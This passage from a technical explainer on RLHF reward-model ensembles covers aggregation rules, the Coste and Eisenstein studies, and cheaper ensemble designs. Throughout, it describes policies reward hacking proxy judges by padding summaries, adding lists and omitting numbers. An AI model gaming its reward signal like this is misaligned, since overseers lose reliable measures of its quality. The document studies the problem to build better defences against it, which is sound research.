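−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + η · (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²

They set η to 0.01. Scores of 11 and 9 give the same first term as scores of 1 and −1, but they sum to 20, which adds a penalty of 0.01 × 400 = 4, while the second pair sums to zero and adds no penalty. Training therefore pulls the scores for each pair towards an average of zero. The paper prints the new term with a plus sign in an objective to be maximised, but it should be a minus. Reward models that learn from ratings of single responses, such as labels for factual accuracy, have no free constant and don't need the extra term.

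Afrin and Shihab point out that standardising each judge's scores over a whole dataset applies only one correction per judge, which leaves offsets that vary from prompt to prompt. Converting scores to ranks doesn't make them suitable for adding either. If a one-point step means different things at different places on a judge's scale, Afrin and Shihab recommend using held-out data to learn a conversion to a common target.

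Differences in the free constants can also look like disagreement between reward models. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, trained ten reward models from the same 2B-parameter model, with the same data and settings. Their scores for a single answer about who created Superman varied widely. Some of that spread may come from different constants rather than disagreement about the answer's quality.

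The unit of the scores matters especially for the variance penalty, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. λ then has to be halved to keep the same ranking. With a standard deviation penalty, λ can stay the same because the mean and the standard deviation both double.

### Small reward models and noisy labels

Coste and colleagues ran the first systematic test of these rules against over-optimisation in RLHF. Their policy was a 1.4B-parameter Pythia model. A 7B reward model served as the gold standard and labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In half of the experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They then trained five proxy reward models, mostly with 44M parameters each, on the same data, including any wrong labels. The five differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights of the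 scoring layer and the order of the data.

In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, the ensembles' final gold score was about 30% higher than the average for single reward models without label noise, and about 75% higher with it. Taking the minimum score or penalising variance showed no over-optimisation. Taking the mean did over-optimise when the labels were noisy, but its final score was still far above that of a single model.

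The benefit looks smaller in direct comparisons than in these percentages. With noisy labels, the ensemble's choice beat a single model's choice on only about 58% of prompts, and the three rules were within half a percentage point of one another. Unlike a win rate, a percentage gain in gold score depends on where zero falls on the gold model's scale.

The choice of rule mattered more with PPO. When the reward models had 7M parameters and noisy labels, policies trained on the mean beat policies trained on a single model on just 50.8% of prompts, compared with 57.9% for the minimum and 59.0% for the variance penalty. With 1.3B reward models, the figures were 56.2% for the mean and 63.1% for the variance penalty. The rule probably matters more here because PPO can move the policy to responses that the starting model would almost never write, which gives it more opportunity to find ones that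 a single reward model overrates.

Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation under PPO and reached higher final gold scores than the mean or a single model. The gold score still declined late in training, and stopping the decline also required a small KL penalty.

During PPO training with clean labels, the variance between the five judges' scores almost tripled when the policy trained on the mean, but grew only slightly under the variance penalty. With noisy labels, the variance started much higher and grew about 2.5-fold under the mean, compared with about 20% under the penalty with λ = 0.1. This fits the idea that a policy trained on the mean learns to produce responses that some judges overrate. It is weaker evidence that the penalty made the rewards accurate, since penalizing disagreement would reduce it even if the judges' shared errors grew.

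The sample answers to one question suggest that shared errors remained. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model named the right one but kept repeating that it was a major hub. The ensemble-trained policies avoided the repetition but invented distances to Seattle–Tacoma airport, which is under 20 miles from the city. The policy trained on the minimum score put it about 43 miles away, and the one trained with the variance penalty put it 70 miles east of the city.

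Ensembles of four judges did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but adding a fifth made little difference in most cases. The formula for the effective number of judges predicts only a small gain from the fifth, from 1.60 to 1.67 if the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5. It predicts a similarly small gain from three to four, so the larger improvement that Coste and colleagues saw there may be partly due to chance, especially as they used a single PPO seed for these comparisons.

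### Larger reward models and human labels

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and reward models of 220M to 3B parameters, and found that the choice of rule made little difference. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which a larger reward model preferred the ensemble's best-of-n choice to a response from the starting policy. Each ensemble had five separately pretrained members.

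| Rule | Summaries, 220M judges | Summaries, 3B judges | Dialogue, 3B judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 68.5 | 85.3 | 77.9 |
| Mean | 72.1 | 90.0 | 81.6 |
| Median | 71.5 | 88.9 | 79.8 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 73.1 | 89.5 | 79.7 |
| Minimum | 72.7 | 88.3 | 79.2 |

Every rule beat a single reward model, by 1.3 to 4.7 points, and the best and worst rules were never more than 2.4 points apart. The mean was usually at or near the top, and the researchers judged the minimum inferior overall. The loss they used had already dealt with the free constants, so these are unlikely to explain why the minimum did worse.

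No way of combining the scores was consistently best under PPO either. In the summarisation runs with 3B judges and the weakest KL penalty, the larger reward model gave average scores of 2.43 for the median, 2.40 for the standard deviation penalty and 2.37 for the mean, compared with 1.73 for a single reward model. When the ensemble members shared their pretraining, the mean scored highest at 2.36, compared with 2.17 for the standard deviation penalty and 2.21 for the median.

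Conservative rules probably help most when individual judges are unreliable in different ways, which would reconcile the two sets of results. In the best-of-n tests, the minimum and the standard deviation penalty did slightly better than the mean only with the smaller judges on summaries, and Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that high variance may be a bigger problem there. The judges in the main experiments of Coste and colleagues were smaller still, and many had learned from noisy labels. With better judges, there is less of this error to remove, and the information that the minimum discards matters more.

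More recent comparisons also give little reason to prefer a conservative rule by default. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2025) trained 1.1B policies with PPO on ensembles of four reward models that differed in their seeds. On a test of helpfulness preferences, the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty picked the preferred response 55.0%, 54.8% and 54.6% of the time. All three ensembles generally earned lower gold rewards than the paper's own method of merging several components into one reward model. However, the gold model was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may share some of their errors. In the mathematics test by Afrin and Shihab, the minimum and a disagreement penalty each got just one more question right than the mean.

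### How strong should the penalty be?

Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values of λ worked. They used 0.5 for their main best-of-n results, and *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) used 0.1 in a similar set-up. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, try to derive the value instead. Imagine an adversary who reweights the judges to make a response look as bad as possible, but pays β for every nat of KL divergence between the new weights and equal ones. The response's reward is then

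r̃ = −β · log((1/J) · Σ exp(−r_j/β))

The adversary's best choice is to weight each judge in proportion to exp(−r_j/β), so low scores count for more. If β is very large, the weights are nearly equal and the reward is close to the mean. As β approaches zero, all the weight moves to the lowest score and the reward becomes the minimum. For values of β in between, the formula expands to m − D/(2β) plus further terms. The first two terms are the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β), and the further terms vanish if the scores follow a normal distribution.

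The variance penalty can go wrong when the scores are far from normally distributed, as they are for Response B. At β = 1, the full formula gives Response B a reward of 1.71. The variance penalty with the matching λ of 0.5 gives 1.22, which is below every judge's score, so no reweighting of the five judges could produce it.

Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's penalty coefficient equal to the policy's KL coefficient, so λ would no longer need to be chosen separately, although they note that the two coefficients need not be equal. Setting them equal gives extreme penalties. Coste and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.01 in their main PPO runs with the variance penalty, which would make λ = 50, a hundred times the value they chose. Response B would then have a reward of about −96. The variance estimate is also rough, with a typical error of about 71% for five judges even if their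 scores are normally distributed. The derivation shows how the rules are related, but no one has yet shown that a λ derived this way works in training.

It also doesn't settle whether to be pessimistic at all. Hahami and colleagues show that a Bayesian treatment of the same uncertainty leads to the same formula with the signs reversed, so disagreement raises the reward. At β = 1, response B would get 3.50 instead of 1.71. The case for pessimism has to rest on which mistakes do more harm. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* that underrating responses does less harm over a long run than overrating them. But they consider using only the minimum score too conservative, because it tends to produce mediocre performance everywhere and depends heavily on which reward models are in the ensemble.

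Their compromise is a weighted average of the lowest score and the score from the reward model whose prediction has the lowest uncertainty. They train the ensemble with a squared-error loss that keeps all members' scores in a consistent range, so that the scores are comparable. In long training runs, average benchmark accuracy was about 4% higher than with standard RLHF. The baseline used an ordinary reward model, so the gain could come from the weighted average, the different reward models, or both.

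### Using disagreement without lowering the score

A large enough penalty for disagreement pushes a contested response's reward below the group mean, so GRPO makes the response less likely even if the judges who liked it were right. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) ignore contested responses instead. If two language-model judges' ratings differ by more than a set fraction of the scale, the response's reward is set to the mean reward of the uncontested responses in its group. The response's advantage is then zero, so it doesn't push the policy in either direction.

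In one experiment, a 4B-parameter model was trained on medical questions and tested on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. Training with one judge alone gave a score of 0.296, and training with the other gave 0.338. Using the plain mean of both judges gave 0.307, which was worse than using the stronger judge alone. Dropping the roughly 5% of responses on which the judges disagreed most raised the score to 0.347.

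Liu and colleagues also tried giving more weight to judges that were confident in their ratings. They set each judge's weight to 1/(1 + v), where v is the variance of the probabilities it assigned to the ratings from 1 to 5. For example, a judge that puts all its probability on 4 has a weight of 1, while one that splits it evenly between 1 and 5 has an average rating of 3 and a weight of 0.2. The combined rating is 3.83, compared with 3.5 for the plain mean. On its own, this weighting scored 0.330, slightly worse than the better single judge. The best configuration of their method scored 0.364.

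That last result needs some caution, because GPT-4o-mini was one of the two judges in the best configuration and also graded the benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions with known answers, the best ensemble beat the best single judge by only 0.412 to 0.406. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) offers some further support for weighting by certainty. It found that giving less weight to uncertain judgements improved training for two policies of 8B and 9B parameters, although it weighted the criteria in a grading rubric rather than different judges.

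Disagreement between scores can also be used to adjust the KL penalty. Banerjee and Gopalan leave the reward unchanged and multiply each response's log-probability ratio by the variance of its scores, so the penalty is larger for drifting towards responses whose scores disagree more. In the worked example, a nat of drift towards B would be penalised about 98 times as heavily as a nat towards A. In a simulation where the variances differed widely, a simplified version of this method cut the standard deviation of the policy's true reward across different draws of the reward model's errors from 0.13 to 0.04, while the average stayed at 4.64.

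## Why do ensembles still get exploited?

If every reward model in an ensemble makes the same error, no aggregation rule can remove it, and a policy can learn to exploit it. In December 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research looked for such shared errors in reward models trained on human data. They also tested whether ensembles are harder to exploit when their reward models have less in common.

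### Ensembles that differ in their pretraining

The simplest way to build an ensemble is to fine-tune one pretrained language model several times with different random seeds, as Coste and colleagues did. The members then share everything the model learned in pretraining. To find out how much this matters, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220M, 770M and 3B parameters). The five differed only in the random seed, which set their initial weights and their sample of web text. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times on each of three tasks, producing 25 reward models per task and size.

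They built two kinds of five-member ensemble from these. Members of a pretrain ensemble come from different pretraining runs, while members of a fine-tune ensemble share a pretraining run and differ only in their fine-tuning seed.

Two of the tasks, summarising Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and replying helpfully in a dialogue, used human preference pairs. The third was summarising news articles, with reward models that scored summaries only on whether the article supported them. The policies were a 770M T5 model for the summaries and a small PaLM 2 model for the dialogues. A larger T5 reward model supplied the gold reward. Because it was trained on the same data as the smaller reward models, the researchers also checked some results with a prompted PaLM 2 model that was not trained on the preference data.

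### Equally accurate, but not interchangeable

The reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. At 3B parameters, the 25 models for TL;DR ranked 71.4% of pairs correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. For dialogue, the figures were 69.2% and 0.6 points.

The reward models differed much more in the responses they picked. When a 3B reward model chose the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choices 2.21 higher on average than a single random summary. Reward models with the same pretraining put the improvement at 1.96, and those with different pretraining put it at 1.68. The first model's estimate was therefore 0.53 too high by the standard of models with different pretraining, but only 0.25 too high by the standard of models with the same pretraining. Two reward models with different pretraining picked the same summary out of 64 only 26% of the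 time, compared with 43% for two with the same pretraining.

This is known as underspecification. The training data determine how a model behaves on similar data, but its behaviour on other data depends partly on chance. Larger models did not solve the problem. Reward models with 220M parameters agreed on the best summary 30% of the time with different pretraining and 59% with the same pretraining, slightly more often than 3B models did.

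PPO increased the disagreement among the reward models. Every 2,000 steps, the researchers sampled five summaries per post from the policy and compared how the reward models ranked them. The rankings became less similar during training, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the reward models had different pretraining. An ensemble can use this kind of disagreement to spot responses that one member overrates.

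### How much the extra diversity helped

With 3B reward models and best-of-64 on TL;DR, choosing by the mean score of a pretrain ensemble gave a win rate of 90.0% against the starting policy, compared with 87.3% for a fine-tune ensemble and an average of 85.3% for single reward models. Different pretraining therefore more than doubled the gain from ensembling. It mattered less for dialogue, where the pretrain ensemble reached 81.6% and the fine-tune ensemble 80.5%. With PaLM 2 as the evaluator, pretrain ensembles also had a significant advantage on TL;DR, but the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly on dialogue.

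The differences were larger under PPO, at least with small reward models. The table shows the gold reward for dialogue policies trained on 220M reward models, using the mean for the ensembles.

| KL coefficient β | Single reward model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, the policies stayed close to the reference model and the choice of ensemble hardly mattered. Halving β from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the gold reward in all three cases, but by far less with the pretrain ensemble than with the others.

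Over-optimisation was rarer with larger reward models. At 770M parameters, moving to the weakest penalty still reduced the gold reward for single models on both preference tasks and for the fine-tune ensemble's mean on summaries, but never for pretrain ensembles. At 3B, the gold reward fell only for single models on dialogue.

These figures may be too favourable, because the gold model could share errors with the reward models it was used to check. Evaluation with PaLM 2 showed more reward hacking, with win rates falling at high KL divergence even for policies trained on 3B reward models.

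### Hacks that the members had in common

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at how the policies' responses had changed. They tracked five features during PPO training with 770M reward models, comparing a pretrain ensemble with its individual members:

- In dialogue, about 50% of the ensemble-trained policy's replies contained lists. Only about 8% of the replies in the preference data did, whether people had preferred or rejected them.
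- TL;DR summaries became twice as long. The preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones.
- The longest passage that a TL;DR summary had in common with its post also doubled in length. The preference data showed only a slight preference for copying.
- News summaries, which earned rewards for factual consistency, became much shorter.
- News summaries also contained fewer numbers. A vague summary makes fewer claims that the article could fail to support.

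The individual members mostly pushed their policies in the same direction, although only three of the five raised the share of lists to around 50%. Ensembles helped little on the news task, and whether their members shared pretraining made almost no difference. The researchers suspect that every reward model for that task rewarded the same easy strategy of writing very little.

No human raters judged these responses, and a list or a longer summary can be an improvement, so the evidence for hacking is that the policies took these features far beyond anything in the preference data.

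Their explanation is that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses in the training data, but underestimate it far away, where all members may extrapolate in the same direction. Suppose that each extra character improves a summary by 0.01 points up to 150 characters and adds nothing after that, and that every training summary is shorter than 150 characters. Five reward models learn evenly spaced values from 0.009 to 0.011 points per character. A summary of 300 characters deserves 1.5 points for its length, but the models give it between 2.7 and 3.3. The mean score is 1.5 points too high and the minimum is 1.2 points too high. A variance penalty with λ = 0.5 lowers the mean by only about 0.02 points, because the five scores are so close together.

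More fine-tuning runs would not help in this example. Monteiro Paes and colleagues say their theorem on growing ensembles explains the same problem.

### Why Coste and colleagues found less exploitation

Two months earlier, Coste and colleagues had found that conservative aggregation rules could prevent over-optimisation, although PPO also needed a small KL penalty. Their ensemble members differed only in fine-tuning seed, so greater diversity can't explain the better result.

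The labels are a more likely reason. Coste and colleagues took their preference labels from the gold reward model and, in the noisy experiments, flipped some at random, so the wrong labels were unrelated to length, lists or any other feature of a response. Human preferences can contain consistent leanings, such as the slight preference for longer summaries in TL;DR, and every reward model trained on them can learn and exaggerate the same leaning.

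The length of training may also matter. Coste and colleagues ran PPO for 3,000 steps in most experiments and plotted the gold reward against KL divergence during training. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each value of β for 20,000 steps, until it had roughly converged. They point out that a policy in the middle of a run may not yet have the highest proxy reward possible at its KL divergence. It may therefore not have found all the exploits available there. The two studies also used different models and training settings, so the step counts alone don't show how much further Eisenstein and colleagues' policies were optimized.

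The results overlap more than the conclusions suggest. Gold reward also did not fall at any penalty tested for the pretrain ensembles with reward models of 770M parameters or more. Eisenstein and colleagues found the shared hacks by examining the responses, and a rising gold reward would not have ruled out such hacks.

### Different base models and different data

Changing the pretraining seed adds modest diversity, because the ensemble members still share an architecture and learn from the same kind of text. Reward models built on different companies' language models should differ more. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* by having reward models score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Among ten leading reward models, those built on Llama ranked words about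 individual achievement, such as "success", relatively higher, while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "friends".

The ten models also differed in their preference data, so the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early in training, then stayed roughly constant for the last two-thirds. It took about 100,000 pairs or more to largely remove the gap, and reward models built on Qwen still differed from both at that point. Different base models can therefore bring different biases to an ensemble, but the study didn't test whether those biases cancel out when a policy trains on the combined score.

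The preference data can also give different base models the same biases. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) examined how small changes to the opening words of a query shift a reward model's preferences. Each base model had its own pattern of bias before preference training, but the patterns were similar after training on the same data. The two studies measured different biases, so both results can hold. Preference training may preserve some inherited differences while causing every member to learn the errors in the data. An ensemble of several model families trained on one preference dataset could still learn to overrate long responses, for example.

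*RewardBench 2* (2025) gives another reason to avoid relying on a single model family. It found that reward models slightly favour text written by their own base model or its relatives, even when the reward models are grouped by the source of their preference data. If the policy and all its judges come from one base model, the judges may all overrate the policy's habits.

Giving each member different preference data as a remedy would leave each one with less to learn from, which is why Coste and colleagues trained every member on all the data. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested a related idea over four rounds of RLHF. In each round, they used a 7B reward model to label preferences on the latest policy's responses, then trained a new reward model. The policies had 410M parameters, and most of the reward models had 70M.

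Averaging the reward models from all rounds gave no significant improvement over using only the latest one. Training one reward model on the pooled data from all rounds worked better, especially between 50 and 200 nats of KL divergence. With 160M reward models, the mean and the minimum improved considerably and came close to the pooled-data result by the fourth round. The ensemble members differed in quality as well as diversity, since the older ones weren't trained on responses from the newer policies. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from varied data, but it suggests pooling the data first if the reward models are small.

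### Do model families fail in different places?

Whether an ensemble can be exploited depends on the weakness. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reward models from five developers' series, with 0.6B to 20B parameters, on 1,203 pairs of a good response and a flawed one designed to fool reward models. In one set of pairs, the flawed responses were legal and policy answers with appropriate caveats removed. A 3B model in the GRM series preferred the good response in only 21% of these pairs, compared with 77% for the 20B InternLM2 model. On one type of pair involving fake or unsupported authority, a 0.6B Skywork model preferred the good response in 34% of pairs and the same InternLM2 model in 98%. An ensemble of such models has a chance of catching a flaw that one member misses.

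On the hard chat questions of RM-Bench, an older benchmark, seven of the eight models preferred the good response less than half the time, and the average was about 30%. Diversity alone can't fix this, because when each model is usually wrong, the majority usually is too. If five models are each right 30% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right only 16% of the time.

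*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang et al., 2026) gives a small example of such a shared mistake. Two popular reward models scored answers to a request to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Both gave Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, a lower score than Jack Sock, who didn't win. Both also gave very different scores to equally correct names. The researchers argue that such differences shouldn't be treated as noise that will average out, because a policy can learn from them.

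Studies of language models in general suggest that diverse judges are getting harder to find. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar errors when they share a developer or architecture, and when they are more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors became more similar as capability increased, particularly among instruction-tuned models. Its preliminary analysis suggests that switching to a different architecture, such as Mamba, may not restore much diversity. Neither result comes from reward models in RLHF. Afrin and Shihab used reward models, but couldn't compare single-family with mixed-family pairs because both of their two-judge ensembles came from the same family.

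### A different kind of check

Using a different kind of judge may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with decision models from two vendors, which are cheaper and faster. Even at high reasoning effort, the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The other decision model's errors were also correlated with the language models' errors on six of seven sets of graded items. Some of this agreement may reflect conventions that the human raters followed but never wrote down, in which case the shared errors come more from misunderstanding the task than from a flaw in the judges' training.

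Known answers are a more independent source of information. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4B policy on grade-school mathematics, rewarding it according to a language model's confidence that its answer was correct. Accuracy eventually collapsed while the reward kept rising, and averaging four judges from different model families did not prevent this. Showing a single judge the correct answer for 10% of the prompts kept accuracy stable, and with 1%, accuracy declined only slightly.

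## Can an ensemble be made cheap?

An ensemble of k separate reward models takes k times as much memory as one model, and k times as much compute to train and score responses. Developers can reduce both by having the members share most of their weights, but members that share more weights tend to make more of the same errors.

### What five reward models cost

At two bytes per parameter, a reward model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 GB, and an ensemble of five takes up 70 GB. Scoring takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a prompt and response of 1,000 tokens take 14 trillion operations with one model and 70 trillion with five. Training with the common Adam optimiser takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 GB for one model. Training the five models one after another takes five times as long as training one but uses no more memory.

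Using five reward models instead of one increases the memory an RLHF run needs by much less than a factor of five, because the reward model is only one part of the run. In PPO with 7B models, the policy and the value critic each need 112 GB because they are being trained, and the frozen reference model needs 14 GB. The total is 252 GB with one reward model and 308 GB with five, an increase of 22%. GRPO has no value critic, so its total rises from 140 GB to 196 GB, an increase of 40%. These figures leave out the working memory for generating and processing text.

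That increase can still be too much. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used three separate 7B reward models for best-of-n but could not run PPO with them. The memory needed for five 7B models could also hold one 35B model instead, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models delay over-optimisation.

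Researchers have tried four cheaper designs. The table estimates their costs for the same 7B model, with five members where the design has members.

| Design | Weights in memory | Operations per 1,000 tokens | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 14 GB | 14 trillion | One run |
| Five separate models | 70 GB | 70 trillion | Five runs |
| One backbone with five heads | 14 GB | 14 trillion | One run |
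| One backbone with five adapters | 14.2 GB | 70 trillion | Five small adapters |
| Five models averaged into one | 14 GB | 14 trillion | Five runs |
| One model with an uncertainty formula | 14.1 GB | 14 trillion | One run |

### Several heads on one backbone

A reward model has a backbone, which is a language model that turns text into a list of numbers called features, and a head, which is the final layer that turns those features into a score. The kind of ensemble that needs the least memory and compute has one backbone and several heads. In a typical 7B model, each head adds only about 4,096 parameters, and the backbone processes each response once.

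*Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) compared a three-headed reward model with three separate models and with a single one. The policy and the reward models had 1.3B parameters, and a 6.7B model supplied the gold reward. When PPO trained the policy on the single model, the gold reward rose and then fell. Using the lowest of the three heads' scores reduced this over-optimisation and, averaged over three seeds, gave a gold reward similar to that from three separate models. The three-headed model needed one pass over the preference data, whereas each separate model made three.

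This result is a little surprising because heads on the same backbone have few ways to differ. If the features are fixed, the Bradley–Terry loss is convex in a head's weights, so heads that train for long enough converge to the same predictions on the training pairs and can differ only where those pairs don't determine the weights. The experiment also trained the backbone, so this holds only approximately. But if the backbone gives the same features to a correct summary and to one with an invented number, no head can score them differently. Ahmed and colleagues also cite Gleave and Irving, who found that disagreement between such heads was only weakly related to the reward model's errors on summaries.

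### Adapters that train to differ

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets the members differ throughout the network. It freezes each weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, where A is r × d, B is d × r, and r is small. With d = 4,096 and r = 32, the correction has about 262,000 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in W. Each member's adapter, the set of all its corrections, changes the features at every layer, so the backbone has to process a response once per member. Adapters therefore save memory but not scoring time.

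Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared heads, adapters and separate models, using three members and a 7B Llama backbone. GPT-4 judged the responses against those of a GPT-3 baseline. Ensembles consistently had higher win rates than a single reward model. In best-of-n, adapters and separate models did best. In PPO, adapters did better than heads, but their lead on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, was only slightly larger than the margins of error (4.35 ± 0.12 against 4.20 ± 0.10). The paper also lists an MT-Bench score of 4.16 for separate models, which is puzzling because the researchers say they could not run PPO with them. Adapters didn't work well on a backbone that had never learned to predict rewards, so the researchers first trained the backbone with several heads on part of the data.

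Adapters may also end up too similar. B starts at zero, so every adapter begins by leaving the backbone unchanged, and each then learns only a small correction. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore rewards the adapters for being different. The method stacks the members' A matrices into one tall matrix and divides its nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) by its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). For two A matrices with one row each, identical rows (1, 0) and (1, 0) give a ratio of 1, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) give √2, or about 1.41. Raising this ratio during training pushes the adapters to respond to different parts of their input.

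With five adapters on a 7B Llama 2 backbone, the ensemble correctly predicted 72.0% of human preferences about helpfulness, compared with 71.0% for an ensemble of ordinary adapters and 68.5% for a single, fully trained reward model. The adapters made up 1.25% of the backbone's parameters. With a 330M backbone on summaries, both kinds of adapter ensemble barely beat the single model, 69.7% to 69.4%.

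Even with the greater diversity, a 1.3B policy trained on the mean score over-optimised unless Zhai and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for disagreement. With the penalty, it earned a higher gold reward than a policy trained on a single reward model, as did a 7B policy in dialogue. The dialogue result is less certain because the gold model had only 3B parameters, fewer than the reward model it was used to check. Zhai and colleagues didn't test separate reward models, so their experiments don't show how much protection is lost by using adapters instead.

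The extra training term also makes the disagreement harder to interpret. It rewards differences between weights, while the preference loss only requires the five members' average score to be right. Some of the disagreement could therefore be a by-product of the training method rather than a sign that a response is doubtful. Because all the adapters share a backbone, the ensemble also lacks the advantage that Eisenstein and colleagues found in members with different pretraining.

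### Averaging weights instead of scores

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) trained several reward models separately and averaged their weights into a single model. This works because the reward models start from the same pretrained model and stay close to it, whereas averaging the weights of unrelated networks usually produces a useless network. When the weights differ only slightly, the averaged model's score is approximately the average of the members' scores. *WARM* varied the data order, learning rate, dropout rate and supervised fine-tuning checkpoint so that the members would make different errors.

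They argue that averaging weights can even be better than averaging scores. In their simplified two-layer model, each training run learns a given feature with probability p, and the feature affects the score only if the first layer detects it and the second layer uses it. In any one run, either both layers have learned the feature or neither has, so averaging scores gives it a weight of p. Averaging weights gives it a strength of p in each layer, and so p² overall. For example, a quirk that one run in five learns gets a weight of 0.2 when scores are averaged but only 0.04 when weights are averaged. Features that every run learns, including shared errors, get full weight either way.

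An experiment with 25% of the training labels flipped fits this account. The model with averaged weights reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than the ensemble with averaged scores, and it was more accurate on summaries unlike those in the training data.

Ramé and colleagues then trained summarisation policies, using Google's PaLM-XXS for the reward models and the larger PaLM-XS for the policies. A policy trained on six averaged reward models beat one trained on the best single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. Averaging ten reward models delayed reward hacking but did not raise peak performance, perhaps because the last four models were less accurate. The win rates may be too favourable because the language model that judged the comparisons had also labelled the reward models' training pairs, so the reward models may share its errors.

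The comparison with an ordinary ensemble used only two members because of the computing resources required. Averaging two models' weights gave a clearly higher reward, as scored by a separate control model, than averaging their scores, but the experiment doesn't show how six averaged models compare with six separate ones. Fu and Xue provide some similar evidence, as their merged reward model generally led to higher gold rewards than ensembles of four. Google has also used the method in released models, and the Gemma 3 technical report (2025) lists weight-averaged reward models among the sources of reward in training.

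An averaged model gives only one score, so there is no disagreement to penalise. The models being averaged also need the same architecture and pretraining, which rules out combining models from different companies.

### Estimating uncertainty from one model

A single reward model can also provide a measure of uncertainty. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, measure how unfamiliar a response's features are. If e is the list of features that the head receives, the uncertainty is

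U = b · √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e), with M = λI + Σ eᵢeᵢᵀ

The sum covers every response in the reward model's training data, I is the identity matrix, λ is a small constant that keeps M invertible, and b scales the uncertainty. Suppose there are two features and λ = 1. If 99 training responses have features (1, 0) and three have (0, 1), M has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With b = 1, a new response with features (1, 0) has an uncertainty of √(1/100) = 0.1, and one with features (0, 1) has √(1/4) = 0.5.

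M⁻¹ can be computed before RLHF begins. With 4,096 features, the formula then takes about 34 million operations per response, which is negligible compared with the backbone's 14 trillion.

The formula is closely related to an ensemble of heads. If the weights of infinitely many heads follow a normal distribution with covariance M⁻¹, the standard deviation of their scores is √(eᵀM⁻¹e). The formula therefore has the same weakness, since it gives a bad response low uncertainty if the backbone gives that response familiar features. M is also computed from individual responses, although the reward model learns only from differences between them. If both responses in every training pair are polite, the formula gives low uncertainty for politeness, even though the pairs give no information about how much to reward it.

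Zhang, Ton and colleagues tested the estimate with a 7B policy, a 7B reward model and a 13B gold model. As PPO widened the gap between the proxy and gold rewards, the uncertainty generally rose. The disagreement between three separate 3B reward models, which together are about as large as the 7B model, followed the gap less closely, especially on summaries, and using five 3B models did not solve the problem.

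They then trained policies using human preference data and tried two ways of applying the estimate. One subtracts a penalty from each response's reward. The other, AdvPO, uses a single worst-case head for the whole policy. Of the heads that are plausible given the training data, it picks the one that scores the policy's responses lowest relative to a set of reference responses. This is less pessimistic than penalising each response separately, because the head that most underrates one response may overrate another. GPT-4 and human labellers compared the results. The table gives the first-named method's win and loss percentages, and the rest were ties.

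| Comparison | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on each response vs ordinary PPO | 33.5 to 27.0 | 50 to 30 |
| Penalty on each response vs three 3B models | 39.5 to 31.0 | 64 to 26 |
| AdvPO vs penalty on each response | 36.0 to 24.5 | 67 to 30 |
| AdvPO vs five adapters | 65.5 to 19.0 | 84 to 16 |
| AdvPO vs AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 to 30.5 | 74 to 17 |

The second row is the fairest test of the estimate against an ensemble, because both methods penalise each response. It shows that one 7B model can do better than three 3B models, but no policy was trained on three 7B models, so we don't know how much performance is lost by giving up a full ensemble. AdvPO's wins are harder to explain. On summaries, much of its advantage came from the high-quality reference responses. Its large lead over adapters may therefore be weak evidence against them, although they clearly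 did worse here than the results of Zhai and colleagues would suggest.

### Which estimate should a developer use?

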